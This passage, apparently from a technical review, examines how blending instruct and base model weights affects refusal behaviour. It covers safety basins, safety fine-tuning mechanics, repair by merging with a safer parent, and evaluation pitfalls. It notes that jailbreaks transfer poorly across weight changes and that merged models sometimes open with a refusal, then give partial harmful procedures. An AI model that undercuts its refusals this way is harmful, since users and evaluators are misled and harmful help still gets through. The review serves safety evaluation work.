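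As expected, the chat model refused far more often than the base model. Moving a short distance from the chat model towards the base model didn't measurably change the refusal rate. This surprised Peng and colleagues, since other researchers had shown that fine-tuning breaks safety training easily. They don't say what range of λ this holds for, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from their result which λ would be safe for Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5.

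With the chat template, the base model responded to some requests by repeating the safety instructions in the template's system prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. The phrase search counted these repetitions as refusals, so a sweep like this could make blends near the base model look safer than they are.

Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four aligned models in random directions, scaled so that a step of size 1 changes each layer's weights by a vector as long as the weights themselves. In all four, safety stayed at its original level for small steps, then collapsed almost all at once. They call the safe region a safety basin. Accuracy on exam questions changed much more gradually.

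In one example, Llama 2 7B Chat could still solve a word problem about a company's spending after a step of 0.25, but it no longer refused a harmful request. The safety-floor argument does not account for a model that keeps its ability but stops refusing. After the same step in the opposite direction, the model still refused.

These random steps are a poor guide to blending. The base model is probably less than 0.25 away from the instruct model on this scale, since an angle of 10 degrees would put them about 0.17 apart, yet it refuses almost nothing. Safety must therefore fall off faster towards the base model than in at least some random directions. This makes sense because training built the safeguards along that direction.

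*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) looks at what safety training changes inside a network. Most of its experiments used a small model trained on an artificial language, in which each prompt contains a string of symbols and the operations to apply to it. Safety training taught the model to output a fixed "null" symbol, the equivalent of a refusal, for certain combinations of operation and string. Neither the operation nor the string is forbidden alone, just as "design" and "bomb" are each harmless in most sentences.

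Jain and colleagues found that the weight changes from safety training acted strongly on unsafe prompts and hardly at all on safe ones. As they moved from the model before safety training to the one after it, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts moved steadily apart. The same happened between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, where they measured activations but not refusals.

Going past λ = 1 made the artificial-language model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, with little loss on safe prompts. This worked only for the weakest of the three training methods tested. The result is consistent with the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw past λ = 1, because their task vector contains all of post-training and this one contains only the safety stage.

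Refusals could still stop suddenly as the weights shift gradually toward the base model, for the same reason that instruction-following might. If a blend's scores are roughly the weighted average of its parents' scores, so is its margin, meaning the lead of a refusing first word over a compliant one. Suppose that for an openly harmful request the instruct model scores refusal 8 points above compliance and the base model scores it 2 points below. The blend's margin is then 10λ − 2, where λ is the instruct model's share of the blend, so a model that always picks the most probable word refuses whenever λ is above 0.2. For a disguised request, the instruct model may score refusal only 1 point above compliance and the base model 3 points below. The margin is then 4λ − 3, and the same model refuses only when λ is above 0.75.

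An equal blend would then refuse the first request and comply with the second. If real blends behave like this, they lose their narrowest refusals first, and a test of only blatant requests would miss much of the damage. Nobody has tested this on Hu and colleagues' models.

### Blending back towards a safe parent

Blending can restore safety when the earlier checkpoint is safer. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data, such as medical conversations, often weakens its refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested blending the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from as a simple repair. Here λ = 0 is the aligned instruct model and λ = 1 is the fine-tuned one.

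They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on four tasks, three times each, and measured safety with 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. These are the results for linear blends:

| Fine-tuning task | Attack success, aligned parent | After fine-tuning | Blend | Task score, parent | After fine-tuning | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
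| Reasoning | 1.2% | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Medical assistance | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Code generation | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The blends kept all of the gain on each task and recovered between 45% and 92% of the lost safety. Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance, without safety data, and the best values were about 0.5 to 0.6. On the medical task, half of the weight change from fine-tuning was therefore enough to learn the skill, and the blend kept nearly all of the parent's refusals. This result is consistent with the flat region that Peng and colleagues found around an aligned model.

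An equal blend of a base and an instruct model may not keep its refusals as well as the blends Farn and colleagues tested. Both of their checkpoints descend from safety training, which LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data had only partly undone, whereas a base model never had that training.

They also report that linear blending preserves safety better than SLERP, with attack success rates of 4.1% and 24.3% respectively on the medical task. As with IFEval, the geometry can't explain such a gap, and the effective coefficients probably differed.

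Later work mostly makes the repair more selective. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned for telecommunications, tries SafeMERGE, which blends the fine-tuned model with a reference model that has had extra safety training instead of with the original parent. This training, on 1,000 safe examples, lowered the HEx-PHI harmfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 7.9 to 2.3 and that of Qwen2 7B Instruct from 11.5 to 3.0, so the reference models are safer than the original parents.

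LED-Merging, another 2025 method, uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for safety and keeps conflicting updates away from them. Someone could try the same when blending an instruct model with its base model, keeping the weights that matter for safety at their instruct values and blending the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest varying the blending coefficient by layer as future work, but only for accuracy and calibration.

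*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that after plain weight merging, some models opened with a refusal and then gave general strategies or partial procedures anyway. Searching for refusal phrases would miss this failure, and the Llama 2 sweep would count such a response as a refusal. The paper presents these cases as examples, without a count that would apply to base-instruct blends.

Testing a blend with existing jailbreak prompts can also make it look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks written for one model often stopped working after a small change to its weights, but noted that an attacker could write new ones that work on the changed model. A fair test of a blend would therefore judge whole responses and include jailbreaks developed against the blend.
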